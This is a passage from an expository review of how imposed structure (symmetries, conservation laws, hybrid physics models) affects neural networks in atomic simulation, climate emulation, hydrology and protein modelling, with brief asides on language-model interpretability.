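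A hard constraint can also impose the wrong symmetry. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this on points in a ring whose labels alternate like the petals of a flower. With *n* petals, rotating a point by 1/*n* of a turn leaves its correct label unchanged. Adly's symmetric model makes *n* rotated copies of each point, runs the same small network on every copy and averages the outputs. With 12 petals, it needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy, while an unconstrained network needed 6,400.

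Another version averaged over the same number of copies but rotated them by the wrong angles. It did clearly worse than the correct version as the number of petals grew. It also seemed to do worse than the version with no constraint, though the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Adly calls the study exploratory, and the estimate of how much data the correct symmetry saves is fragile. In theory, doubling the number of petals should double the saving, a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. The main experiment gave a slope of 1.28, with a cautious interval from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced training sizes gave −0.82.

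#### Enforcing a symmetry when the model is in use

The comparison with augmentation is the most informative part of Adly's study. The augmented network was trained on all *n* rotated copies of each input, with a loss that depended on their average output, but it received only one copy at test time. With three or more petals, it never reached 80% accuracy in the main experiment, even with 6,400 examples. When Adly also averaged its outputs over the rotated copies at test time, it matched the symmetric model exactly, with identical accuracy after every round of training.

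The two models matched because they had become the same model. Both had the same weights, trained on the same averaged output, and they had differed only in whether the averaging continued after training. The averaging step produced the symmetry, so nothing required the network to be symmetric without it.

This is weaker evidence against ordinary augmentation, which usually counts each rotated copy as a separate example and so trains the network to be right on every copy, whereas Adly's loss required only the average to be right. The exact match also holds only for models that average their final outputs. Networks with symmetric internal layers, such as Wang's, also restrict the intermediate computation, which averaging outputs cannot reproduce. Internal symmetry matters more for interpretability, because a model can have perfectly symmetric outputs while the network that produces them is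 as hard to interpret as before.

### Small violations that accumulate over time

In many scientific simulations, a network makes millions of predictions in a row, each starting from the result of the last. A violation of the imposed structure that is too small to notice in one prediction can then ruin the simulation. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) studied this in simulations of atoms, where at each step a model calculates the force on every atom and a program moves the atoms slightly in response.

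One type of model predicts a single number, the potential energy V of the whole arrangement, and computes the forces as its downhill slope:

force on atom *j* = −∂V/∂r*ⱼ*

where r*ⱼ* is the atom's position. Such forces are conservative, which means that moving the atoms around any closed path and back to where they started takes no net energy. The guarantee holds for any V, including an inaccurate one. A direct model leaves out the energy and predicts the forces straight from the positions. It is faster, because calculating the slope typically makes a prediction two to three times as expensive, but nothing ensures that its forces are the slope of any energy.

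A test set can miss the difference between a model that conserves energy and one that doesn't. For example, the true force on a particle of mass 1 on a spring might be (−x, −y), which pulls it toward the centre. One model makes this pull 1% too strong. Its force still comes from an energy, 1.01(x² + y²)/2, so the particle can circle forever without speeding up. Another model gets the pull right but adds a sideways push, (−0.01y, 0.01x). Both models' forces are wrong by the same amount at every point.

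But on a counterclockwise circle of radius r, the sideways push always points in the direction of motion. One loop has length 2πr, so the push adds 0.01r × 2πr, or about 0.063r², to the particle's energy. The orbit's total energy is r², so the particle gains about 6% per loop and its energy doubles in roughly 11 loops. The average force error measures only the size of the errors, not whether they add up along the path and cause this drift.

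Bigi and colleagues found this in simulated liquid water. Their direct model was faster than the conservative model, but its force error on test data was about 30% higher (24.8 versus 19.4 milli-electronvolts per ångström). They also measured how far each direct model's forces were from being conservative, on a scale from 0 (fully conservative) to 1 (no conservative part), and theirs scored only 0.004. Even so, in a simulation that should have kept its total energy constant, it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), starting from around 300 kelvin. ORB, a widely used general-purpose model that had not trained on this water data, heated it ten times faster. With the conservative model, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

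Such simulations usually control temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the direct model's water within about 0.1 degrees of the target on average. But it slowed the atoms' diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer, which cancelled the direct model's speed advantage.

A gentler thermostat that adjusts only the total kinetic energy also gave nearly the right average temperature, but the hydrogen atoms were 4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot. With ORB, the hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen 70 degrees too cold. Correcting the average, which is what everyone monitors, had hidden these errors. Similarly, an overseer who corrects the one internal signal they monitor in a language model could hide faults in the rest of the model.

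Bigi and colleagues report that models of atoms can learn rotational symmetry from augmented data, without a hard constraint, with negligible or easily controlled effects on results. Energy conservation is harder to teach this way because it restricts how the forces change as the atoms move, and no transformation of the inputs produces examples of it. A training penalty could target violations directly, but calculating it exactly can take three passes through the model for every atom. Bigi and colleagues expect the energy drift to shrink as models become more accurate, since the true forces conserve energy.

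Their preferred solution trains one model to predict both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at most steps and corrects them at every eighth step with conservative forces derived from the energy. The results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. This works because the finished model can still compute the constrained forces needed to correct the unconstrained ones.

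### Exact conservation in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres wide, too coarse to represent individual clouds. Researchers have trained networks on short, detailed simulations to estimate the effect of clouds. To be useful for projecting climate change, such a network must work in a warmer world than the one it was trained on and conserve energy closely enough that false heating doesn't overwhelm the effect of carbon dioxide.

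In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) trained networks to take 304 numbers describing the state of the atmosphere and predict 218 more, such as the rates of heating and moistening at each height. Four conservation laws connect these numbers, covering energy, water mass, and the radiation from the Earth and the Sun. In the hard-constrained version, the network predicted 214 outputs and the laws determined the other four. The other versions had a weak penalty for violating the laws, a strong penalty, or no constraint. The researchers trained every version on a simulated ocean-covered planet, then tested it on the same planet with its surface 4 degrees warmer.

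| Network | Error, training climate | Error, 4 degrees warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Weak penalty | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Strong penalty | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Built-in laws | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the warmer climate, violations of the conservation laws grew 16-fold in the network trained with a weak penalty and 94-fold in the one trained with a strong penalty, though both still conserved far better than the unconstrained network. The network with the laws built in satisfied them to rounding error in both climates, but its prediction error more than tripled in the warmer one. That error was about 10% lower than the unconstrained network's, but higher than that of both penalised networks, neither of which satisfied the laws exactly.

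The table also shows that the unconstrained network's violation of the laws rose more than 600-fold in the warmer climate, which would have alerted anyone monitoring it. The network with built-in laws was nearly as inaccurate but gave no such warning.

Beucler and colleagues initially concluded that physical constraints improve generalisation, but their later papers are more cautious. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues report that the hard-constrained network came within 3% of the best unconstrained error in the training climate. However, they warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) reports that hard-constrained and soft-constrained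 networks both failed in the warmer tropics, with errors including a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens the air.

This is partly because, when the true values and the predictions both obey a conservation law, the errors must cancel in that law's total but need not be small. A network can predict too much moisture at one height and too little at another and still conserve water. Four equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs free. The 2019 journal study found a small sign of this even in the training climate, where the built-in laws improved the combined heating and moistening term in the energy equation but not its separate components.

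#### Changing the variables

Changing the inputs helped more. The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature, so a warmer climate produces humidity values outside the network's training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour divided by the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. Beucler and colleagues used relative humidity as the input instead of the amount of vapour, and also rescaled the outputs by the energy flowing up from the surface. Both steps significantly improved predictions in the warmer climate, although some errors remained because convection reaches higher as the climate warms.

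*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to temperature, replacing it with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air. Networks with the transformed variables remained accurate across three atmospheric models and a range of climates. The tests covered single predictions, so they do not rule out slow drift like that in the water simulations. The paper also mentions two networks from other groups, one for ocean currents and one for thunderstorms, that generalized to warmer climates without transformed variables. This may be because both relied heavily on velocities, whose distribution shifted only slightly.

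In these cases, knowledge about the problem helped most when it made unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. While a conservation law restricts the answer, a well-chosen variable creates this resemblance and so lets the network reuse what it learned. Constraints such as sparsity in a language model don't create it, so they give no reason to expect that the active neurons will represent the same things on an unfamiliar prompt as they did in training.

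Designers can also try to learn suitable variables. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) trained one network to re-encode the inputs and another to predict the effects of clouds and moisture from the new encoding. A penalty pushed the encodings of inputs from the present-day and warmer climates toward the same distribution. Training therefore used inputs from the warmer climate, but never the correct outputs for them. The scores below are the share of variation in the outputs that each network explained, so 1 is perfect.

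| Inputs | Training climate | 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature and moisture | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned encoding | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned encoding was the most accurate, but relative humidity and buoyancy gave the most consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training from different random starts. They suggest that training may produce a different learned encoding each time. This matters little for forecasting rain, but it makes the model harder to interpret, because someone would have to work out what each new encoding means, while relative humidity means the same thing in every network that uses it.

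## When a flexible part of the model takes over from the imposed part

In the climate example, four conservation laws left 214 of 218 outputs to the network. A hybrid model imposes more structure by combining a known equation, whose parameters people can read, with a neural network that supplies whatever the equation leaves out. For example, the equation might describe how gravity moves a pendulum while the network learns the effect of friction. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, recommend this design partly because the network does not have to relearn established physics.

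The parameters are what make a hybrid model readable, but they can lose their meaning if training adjusts them together with the network. Suppose a swimmer is heading downstream, and a model predicts the distance y after x hours as

y = ax + r(x)

where *a* is the swimmer's own speed and r, a neural network, is the distance added by the current. The measured distances after 1, 2 and 3 hours are 2.1, 3.9 and 6.3 km. If r can be any function, every value of *a* fits these data perfectly.

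| a | r(1), r(2), r(3) | Sum of squares of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1, 3.9, 6.3 | 59.31 |
| 2.06 | 0.04, −0.21, 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −2.9, −6.1, −8.7 | 121.31 |

With a = 0, the network produces the entire prediction, but the model still has a parameter labelled "swimming speed". The prediction error is zero in every row, so training on that error does not favour any row over the others.

### Making the free part as small as possible

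One remedy is to choose the *a* that leaves the least for r to explain. Minimising the sum of squares gives

a = (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9 + 3 × 6.3) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 28.8 / 14 ≈ 2.06

*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to systems that change over time. The rate of change is modeled as F_p + F_a, where F_p is the known equation with adjustable parameters and F_a is a network. The method, APHYNITY, looks for the smallest F_a that lets the model reproduce the observed trajectories.

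They prove when this problem has exactly one solution. To fit perfect data, F_p + F_a must equal the true rate of change F at every observed state, so F_a must equal F − F_p. The smallest F_a therefore comes from the allowed equation closest to F, which makes this another projection. A solution exists if there is always at least one closest equation, and it is unique if there is always exactly one. With their measure of size, there is always exactly one if the set of allowed equations is closed and convex. Convex means that a blend of any two allowed equations is also allowed. Without convexity, two equations can tie. If *a* could only be 1 or 3 and the data lay exactly on y = 2x, both values would leave an equally large r.

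The method's answer can be unique and still be wrong. Suppose the swimmer's true speed is 1.5 km/h and the current adds 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 km. The total distances are the same as before, so the method still returns 2.06. It attributes most of the current's effect to the swimmer because that effect also grows with time. The method recovers the true parameter only if the missing part doesn't resemble the known part, which nobody can check from these data alone. The proof also assumes that training finds the minimum. In practice, Yin and colleagues minimise the size of F_a plus a weighted prediction error, and keep raising the weight as long as errors remain.

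They tested the method on simulated systems with known parameters, giving it either the complete equation or one with a missing term. The table shows the average error in the estimated parameters.

| Equation supplied | Equation alone | With unrestricted network | With smallest network part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion, reaction missing | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Reaction and diffusion, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
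| Wave, damping missing | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Wave, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum, friction missing | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum, complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

The second row shows most clearly how the parameters can lose their meaning. The equation was already complete, but adding the network raised the parameter error from 0.17% to 25.4%. The combined model still predicted far better than a purely neural one, so its accuracy didn't reveal the problem. When the equation is incomplete, leaving the network out also distorts the parameters, because they shift to absorb the missing effect. Restricting the network made little difference for waves, so an unrestricted network doesn't always distort the parameters.

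Designers can also limit the network's inputs. If r depended only on some other quantity z, two measurements with the same z and different x would give a = (y₁ − y₂)/(x₁ − x₂), however flexible r was. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, study when data can determine the parameters and the unknown function in models of chemical reactions. They distinguish ambiguity inherent in the model, as in y = ax + r(x), from ambiguity caused by scarce or noisy data. They find that adding a network to a known equation can sometimes make very little difference to either kind.

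### Comparing the model with its physics-only version

Penalising the size of F_a makes sense when the network's contribution is added to the equation. *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) also covers other arrangements, such as a network that reshapes the equation's solution. In this model, an encoder estimates the equation's parameters from a recording of the system, and a decoder solves the equation with those parameters and passes the result through further networks. Takeishi and Kalousis warn that if these networks are flexible enough, training for accuracy alone may leave the equation with no useful role.

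Two kinds of penalty limit how much the decoder networks can take over from the equation. The first penalizes the difference between the model's output and that of a version with its decoder networks switched off. The second uses the equation to simulate recordings with known parameters and trains the encoder to recover those parameters. Because real recordings include effects that the equation lacks, the encoder also learns to convert each recording into what the equation alone would have produced.

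On simulated pendulums with friction and an outside force, the hybrid model without these penalties reconstructed the motion with an average error of 0.370, versus 0.438 for a purely neural model. But its estimates of the pendulum's natural frequency, which was about 2 in a typical example, had an average error of 1.04. With the penalties, the frequency error fell to 0.229 and the reconstruction error was 0.363. The equation alone estimated the frequency about as well (0.232) but reconstructed the motion much worse (1.55). In a second system, where a substance spreads and drifts, the penalties cut the error in the diffusion coefficient from 0.258 to 0.0095, but the reconstruction error rose slightly, from 0.0404 to 0.0437. Takeishi and Kalousis attribute that rise to coarse tuning, and a finer setting removed it.

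No uniqueness theorem supports this method, and Takeishi and Kalousis acknowledge that training can still settle on meaningless parameters. The method also needs an equation that explains much of the data, because otherwise the first penalty pulls the whole model toward a poor approximation.

### River models with deliberately bad structure

All the parameter errors above come from simulated systems, where the right equation is known. Hydrology offers a harder test with real data. Traditional models predict a river's flow by routing rain and melted snow through a series of storages, such as soil and groundwater, which drain at rates set by a few parameters. In the hybrid version, a neural network adjusts those parameters every day. The network has no direct path to the output, so every prediction must pass through the storages. This looks like a much tighter constraint than y = ax + r(x).

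In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested how much this structure constrains the model. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from day to day, on river basins across Great Britain. They started with a conventional storage model that had five storages and eight parameters. They then replaced it with a single storage, and later with a deliberately implausible model called "NonSense", in which water passes through the groundwater storages before it reaches the soil.

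The table gives median scores across 669 basins for years outside the training period. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The last column shows how well the water level in the model's storage tracked independent estimates of soil moisture, which none of the models had trained on.

| Imposed structure | Fixed parameters | Parameters set by network | Soil-moisture correlation, with network |
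|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional storages | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

With fixed parameters, the structures scored in the order a hydrologist would rank them. When the network set the parameters, the single bucket scored slightly better than the conventional model, so anyone using these scores to decide which structure best described the rivers would have chosen the bucket. Even the NonSense hybrid beat the conventional model with fixed parameters in 60% of basins. None of the hybrids beat the plain network.

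The soil-moisture results are weak evidence that the storages kept their meaning, because a storage in an absurd position tracked soil moisture almost as well as one in a sensible position. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends heavily on rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. A post hoc method did better than the hybrid. In earlier work, other researchers had trained a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's internal values, to extract soil moisture from a plain LSTM, and it reached a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, though, the probe needed soil-moisture data for training.

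The parameters followed the seasons in a way that made hydrological sense in one basin, but fluctuated rapidly in another, where the hybrid scored 0.90 against 0.73 with fixed parameters. The network can influence the predicted flow only through the parameters, so it has to use them to make up for whatever the storages lack. A parameter labelled as soil capacity then also carries other information about the coming flow, which is a form of leakage. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the network partially compromises the model's interpretability, but that a well-designed structure preserves some of it.

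#### Floods larger than any in training

The imposed structure might matter more when a model is tested on conditions unlike its training data. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models of 531 American basins only on years without a flood of the size expected once in five years, then tested them on years with such floods. Their hybrid model used 16 copies of a storage model in parallel, and most of its parameters stayed constant over time.

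Over the whole test period, the plain LSTM had a median score of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and a storage model with fixed parameters 0.64. For floods expected less than once in 25 years, the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the variation between random starts.

The structure made one clear difference by removing the ceiling on predictions. An LSTM's internal values are bounded, so its predictions are too, and in this experiment they couldn't exceed 83.9 mm of water per day over the basin. The hybrid had no such limit, because its storages can hold any amount of water and must account for all of it. In a group of very wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, where some floods exceeded the LSTM's limit, the hybrid did better on the rarest events. The experiment exaggerates this advantage, since training on larger floods would raise the LSTM's ceiling. All the models also badly underestimated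 the largest floods. The hybrid did so partly because a parameter reached the edge of its permitted range, so the network couldn't adapt the storages any further.

### Measuring how much the imposed part contributes

A hybrid model's accuracy therefore does not show that its readable part produces the predictions, and developers have to measure that part's contribution separately. Yin and colleagues' method lets them do this by measuring the size of the network's term. In their pendulum tests, the term's squared size was 132 when the equation left out friction and 8.5 when the equation was complete. The NonSense model can serve as a control. If a structure that nobody believes scores nearly as well as a sensible one, the score is not evidence for the sensible one. The same control could work for a language model that combines named concepts with a residual channel, even though nobody knows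 that model's true parameters.

In the river models, the network has no separate term to measure, so Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal values, which is higher when they vary more widely over time. They first generated artificial river flows from a storage model with known parameters. When the hybrid contained this true model, the network did not override it and held the parameters almost constant at the correct values. When they added an unnecessary parameter, the network set it to zero. When they imposed the wrong structure, the network varied the parameters constantly and its entropy rose, but the predictions were still practically perfect, so accuracy could not reveal that the network was overriding the structure.

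On the real British rivers, the plain LSTM had lower entropy than all three hybrids in 91% of basins, which suggests that the storages usually made the network's task harder. The conventional hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 of 671 basins. These comparisons are harder to interpret than those on artificial data because the models were not equally accurate.

Low entropy doesn't prove that the network uses the structure as intended either. The NonSense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced how it worked in one basin. The network adjusted the drainage of the first storage so that its level hardly changed. It also kept the soil's capacity almost equal to the water already in the soil, so any new water flowed straight out. Two of the three storages kept their labels but no longer stored water in any useful sense. In the same basin,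 the conventional hybrid also bypassed its slow groundwater storage, and this could not be seen in its predicted flow.

Giving the network less control limits such workarounds. But when Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the network vary only one of the conventional model's eight parameters, the hybrid did only slightly better than the conventional model with fixed parameters.

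## What imposed structure costs in accuracy, data and compute

Imposed structure can have drawbacks, as it did in the restricted river model, for three reasons. The structure may not match the data, so that no weights can both obey it and fit the data. It may match the data but make good weights harder to find. Or it may require operations that run slowly on current hardware, which is best at large matrix multiplications. Better training methods can help with the second problem and faster code with the third, but neither can fix a structure that doesn't match the data.

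A correct constraint can also reduce the amount of data a model needs, as the right symmetry did in the petal experiment. The net effect of a constraint therefore depends on both whether it is correct and how much data the designer has.

### Conserving water when the records don't balance

Water in a river basin obeys conservation of mass, but the recorded amounts may not balance, because rainfall measurements contain errors and springs can bring in water that fell outside the basin. A model that conserves the recorded water exactly therefore imposes a balance that its data don't satisfy.

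Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, built conservation into an LSTM. The memory cells of an ordinary LSTM hold arbitrary numbers, whereas here each cell holds an amount of water. Let c be the list of stored amounts and x the day's rain. The network computes

m = Rc + ix

released water = o × m

new storage = (1 − o) × m

The shares in i add up to 1, so they divide the rain among the cells without changing the total. Each column of the table R also adds up to 1, so R moves water between cells without creating or destroying any. The fractions in o set how much water leaves each cell. If a single cell holds 10 mm, receives 5 mm and releases 20%, then 3 mm leaves and 12 mm stays. Training can change where the water goes, but stored plus released water always equals the earlier storage plus the rain. Some water never reaches the river, mostly because it evaporates, and the network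 can send this water to a cell that doesn't count toward the river's flow.

This structure helps a great deal where conservation holds exactly. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100, a task in which the total is conserved by definition. On sequences like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.004 for the conserving network and 0.008 for an ordinary LSTM. On sequences of 1,000 numbers, the errors were 0.009 and 0.727, respectively.

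The results were different for rivers. In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) compared the same two kinds of network on American basins, using two rainfall datasets whose long-term totals differ. They wanted to test the hydrologist Keith Beven's suggestion that unbalanced records might explain why neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models, which all conserve water. The table gives median scores, where 1 is again perfect.

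| Test | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Traditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues, 447 basins | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.676 (best of ten) |
| Frame and colleagues, Daymet rainfall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Frame and colleagues, NLDAS rainfall | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Enforcing conservation lowered the score by at most 0.02, and in the second and third rows the difference is within the margin of error. In the first test, the conserving network did slightly better on peak flows, underestimating them by a median of 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the unconstrained network. Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation does some harm but explains only a small part of the traditional models' disadvantage. With Daymet rainfall, it accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap.

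That conclusion depends somewhat on the measure. Frame and colleagues calculated how much information each model's predictions carry about the observed flow, with all basins pooled. With Daymet rainfall, the ordinary LSTM scored 0.40, the conserving LSTM 0.37 and the traditional model 0.33. By this measure, conservation accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary LSTM and the traditional model.

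The constraint reduces accuracy so little partly because the network can absorb rainfall errors in its loss cell. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on a basin, 30 mm evaporates and 70 mm reaches the river. If the recorded rainfall is 120 mm, the network can still predict the flow correctly by sending 50 mm to the loss cell. If it is 80 mm, the network can send 10 mm there. Only a record below 70 mm would force an error in the total flow. The Daymet data probably overstate rainfall in the eastern United States. The traditional model predicted far too much flow there, while the conserving network largely avoided this error, presumably by sending the surplus to the loss cell. Anyone who read the loss cell as evaporation would then get a figure that included the measurement error. The constraint can therefore make a readable variable misleading even when it barely affects accuracy.

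#### Relaxing the law

Some designers relax conservation of mass by letting the model add or remove a little water. In *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025), a simple storage model relaxed in this way beat the strict version in 71% of basins, and the median of a related score rose from 0.72 to 0.76. These gains may reflect structure missing from the model rather than a fault in the conservation law. They were largest in the mountainous west and the northwest, and the paper suggests that the model was adding water to make up for having no explicit treatment of snow.

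In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain in a snow-fed basin in Colorado. Relaxing conservation raised the score at the basin's outlet from 0.76 to 0.81 for a network that tracks water separately in each cell of a map. For networks that treat the basin as a single unit, relaxing conservation raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 when they were trained on 532 basins but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.57 when they were trained on this basin alone.

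The map-based networks predicted the river well but released winter snow too early instead of holding it until spring. Conservation constrains the total amount of water, not when it leaves, so it could not prevent this error. Wang and colleagues caught it only because they had independent snow data.

### Finding out which assumption helps

When a structured model beats a plain one, designers can easily credit the wrong part of the structure. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, studied a well-known case. A Hamiltonian neural network takes the positions q and momenta p of a mechanical system and outputs a single number H, which plays the role of energy. The motion follows from the slopes of H:

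dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

H stays constant in any motion that follows these equations. Such networks predicted simple mechanical systems much better than networks that output the rates of change directly. Researchers commonly attributed this to energy conservation.

However, the network conserves the energy it has learned, which may differ from the true energy. Suppose a weight on a spring has true energy (p² + q²)/2, but the network has learned (p² + 1.1q²)/2. If the weight starts at rest at q = 1, its true energy is 0.5 and its learned energy is 0.55. The network keeps the learned energy at 0.55, so when the weight passes through the centre (q = 0), p² is 1.1 and the true energy has risen by 10% to 0.55.

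Gruver and colleagues found that, among models with the same prediction error, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than unconstrained ones. In both kinds, the energy error grew steadily over time. Conserving the learned energy can still prevent runaway heating, as it did in the water simulations. Hamiltonian motion also preserves the area of a patch of starting states as it moves through the space of positions and momenta. When Gruver's team trained an unconstrained network with a penalty for violating this property, the benefit was negligible, even at the best penalty strength.

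Most of the gain came from a much simpler assumption, that position changes only through velocity. Gruver and colleagues built this into an unconstrained network by having it predict only the acceleration, and on many systems it roughly matched the Hamiltonian networks. The Hamiltonian networks still did better on chains of pendulums described by their joint angles, because the formula for the energy there is much simpler than the equations of motion and so is easier to learn. This advantage disappeared for springs in ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complex.

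In tests on simulated robots with motors and ground contact, networks with the full Hamiltonian structure did worse than unconstrained ones on every robot, and the network that predicted acceleration did best. Gruver and colleagues say that the Hamiltonian networks could in principle have represented the motion, but their structure made the training data very hard to fit. This optimisation problem had not appeared on simple pendulums, where Hamiltonian networks modelled friction without much difficulty. A constraint that causes little trouble in a small demonstration may therefore reduce accuracy on a harder task.

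### Built-in symmetry as compute grows

Many researchers expect built-in structure to matter less as data and compute increase. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested this for symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections. They simulated three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, then trained two kinds of transformer, one with the symmetry built in and one without, to predict the position of every corner of every object at the next moment. They trained models of various sizes at each compute budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

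The symmetric transformer won at every budget, with roughly half the loss. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable losses fitted these curves:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

symmetric: 0.14 / C^0.236

According to these curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 20 times as much compute to match the symmetric one at the smallest budget, and about 9 times as much at the largest. The curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations if extended, but their exponents are too uncertain to support that extrapolation. Brehmer and colleagues treat the exponents as compatible with a constant advantage for the symmetric transformer.

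The symmetric transformer's advantage with limited data was easier to match. With a fixed training budget and few distinct examples, the ordinary transformer performed far worse. Randomly rotating, shifting and reflecting the examples closed this gap when training passed through the data thousands of times. When training used each example only once, these transformations made no difference, and the symmetric transformer still performed better.

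However, the comparison measures compute in operations, not training time. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same number of operations could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time, partly because the symmetric transformer uses many small operations that leave the hardware idle. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most or all of a 9- to 20-fold compute advantage. The researchers expect better code to narrow this difference, but it still matters to a developer choosing a model today.

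The mass-conserving LSTM can also need more compute than an ordinary LSTM. Its most flexible version recalculates the table R every day, so the work per step grows with the cube of the number of memory cells rather than the square. Keeping R fixed brings the growth back down to the square but makes the network less flexible.

### Leaving symmetry to the data

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known model to have dropped built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, replaced this part with a diffusion model, which starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. AlphaFold 3 learns the symmetry from rotated examples instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues,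 its developers found that built-in symmetry offered no benefit.

AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about the drawbacks of built-in symmetry, because its developers changed other things when they removed it. *From thermodynamics to protein design* (2025), a review, counts the redesign of the network's main processing stack as a second major change. But learning symmetry from rotated examples has spread to other models. *Proteina* (2025) describes a protein generator with about 400 million parameters, an ordinary transformer that learned approximate rotational symmetry from randomly rotated proteins. *3D-GSRD* (2025) uses rotated examples to train a model of molecules, because symmetric layers add computation, restrict which features the network can use and are harder to scale.

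Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much accuracy such models lose by being imperfectly symmetric. They rotate a molecule, run the model, rotate the output back and repeat this for many rotations. For squared error, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

average loss = error of the average answer + spread of the answers around their average

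If the true value is 1.5 and a model predicts 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for three rotations of the same input, the average squared error is 0.257. Of this, 0.25 comes from the error in the average prediction and 0.007 from variation between the predictions, so imperfect symmetry accounts for under 3% of the loss.

In three tasks involving molecules, this share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. For predicting the forces on atoms, it fell to about 0.1%. Shen and colleagues explain that the symmetry is much easier to learn than the rest of the task because the part of the loss that measures it has far more even curvature. They also cite reports that symmetric networks can run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because the code for symmetric networks is less optimised. Unless that gap narrows, an ordinary network may reach a lower loss in the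 same computing time.

There were exceptions. When the force model trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its symmetry error kept growing after the early drop. In a protein generator, symmetry error still made up about 6% of the loss at one noise level after a million steps. Even a small share of the loss can matter more than its size suggests. In the water simulations, a tiny non-conservative part of the forces was enough to heat the liquid.

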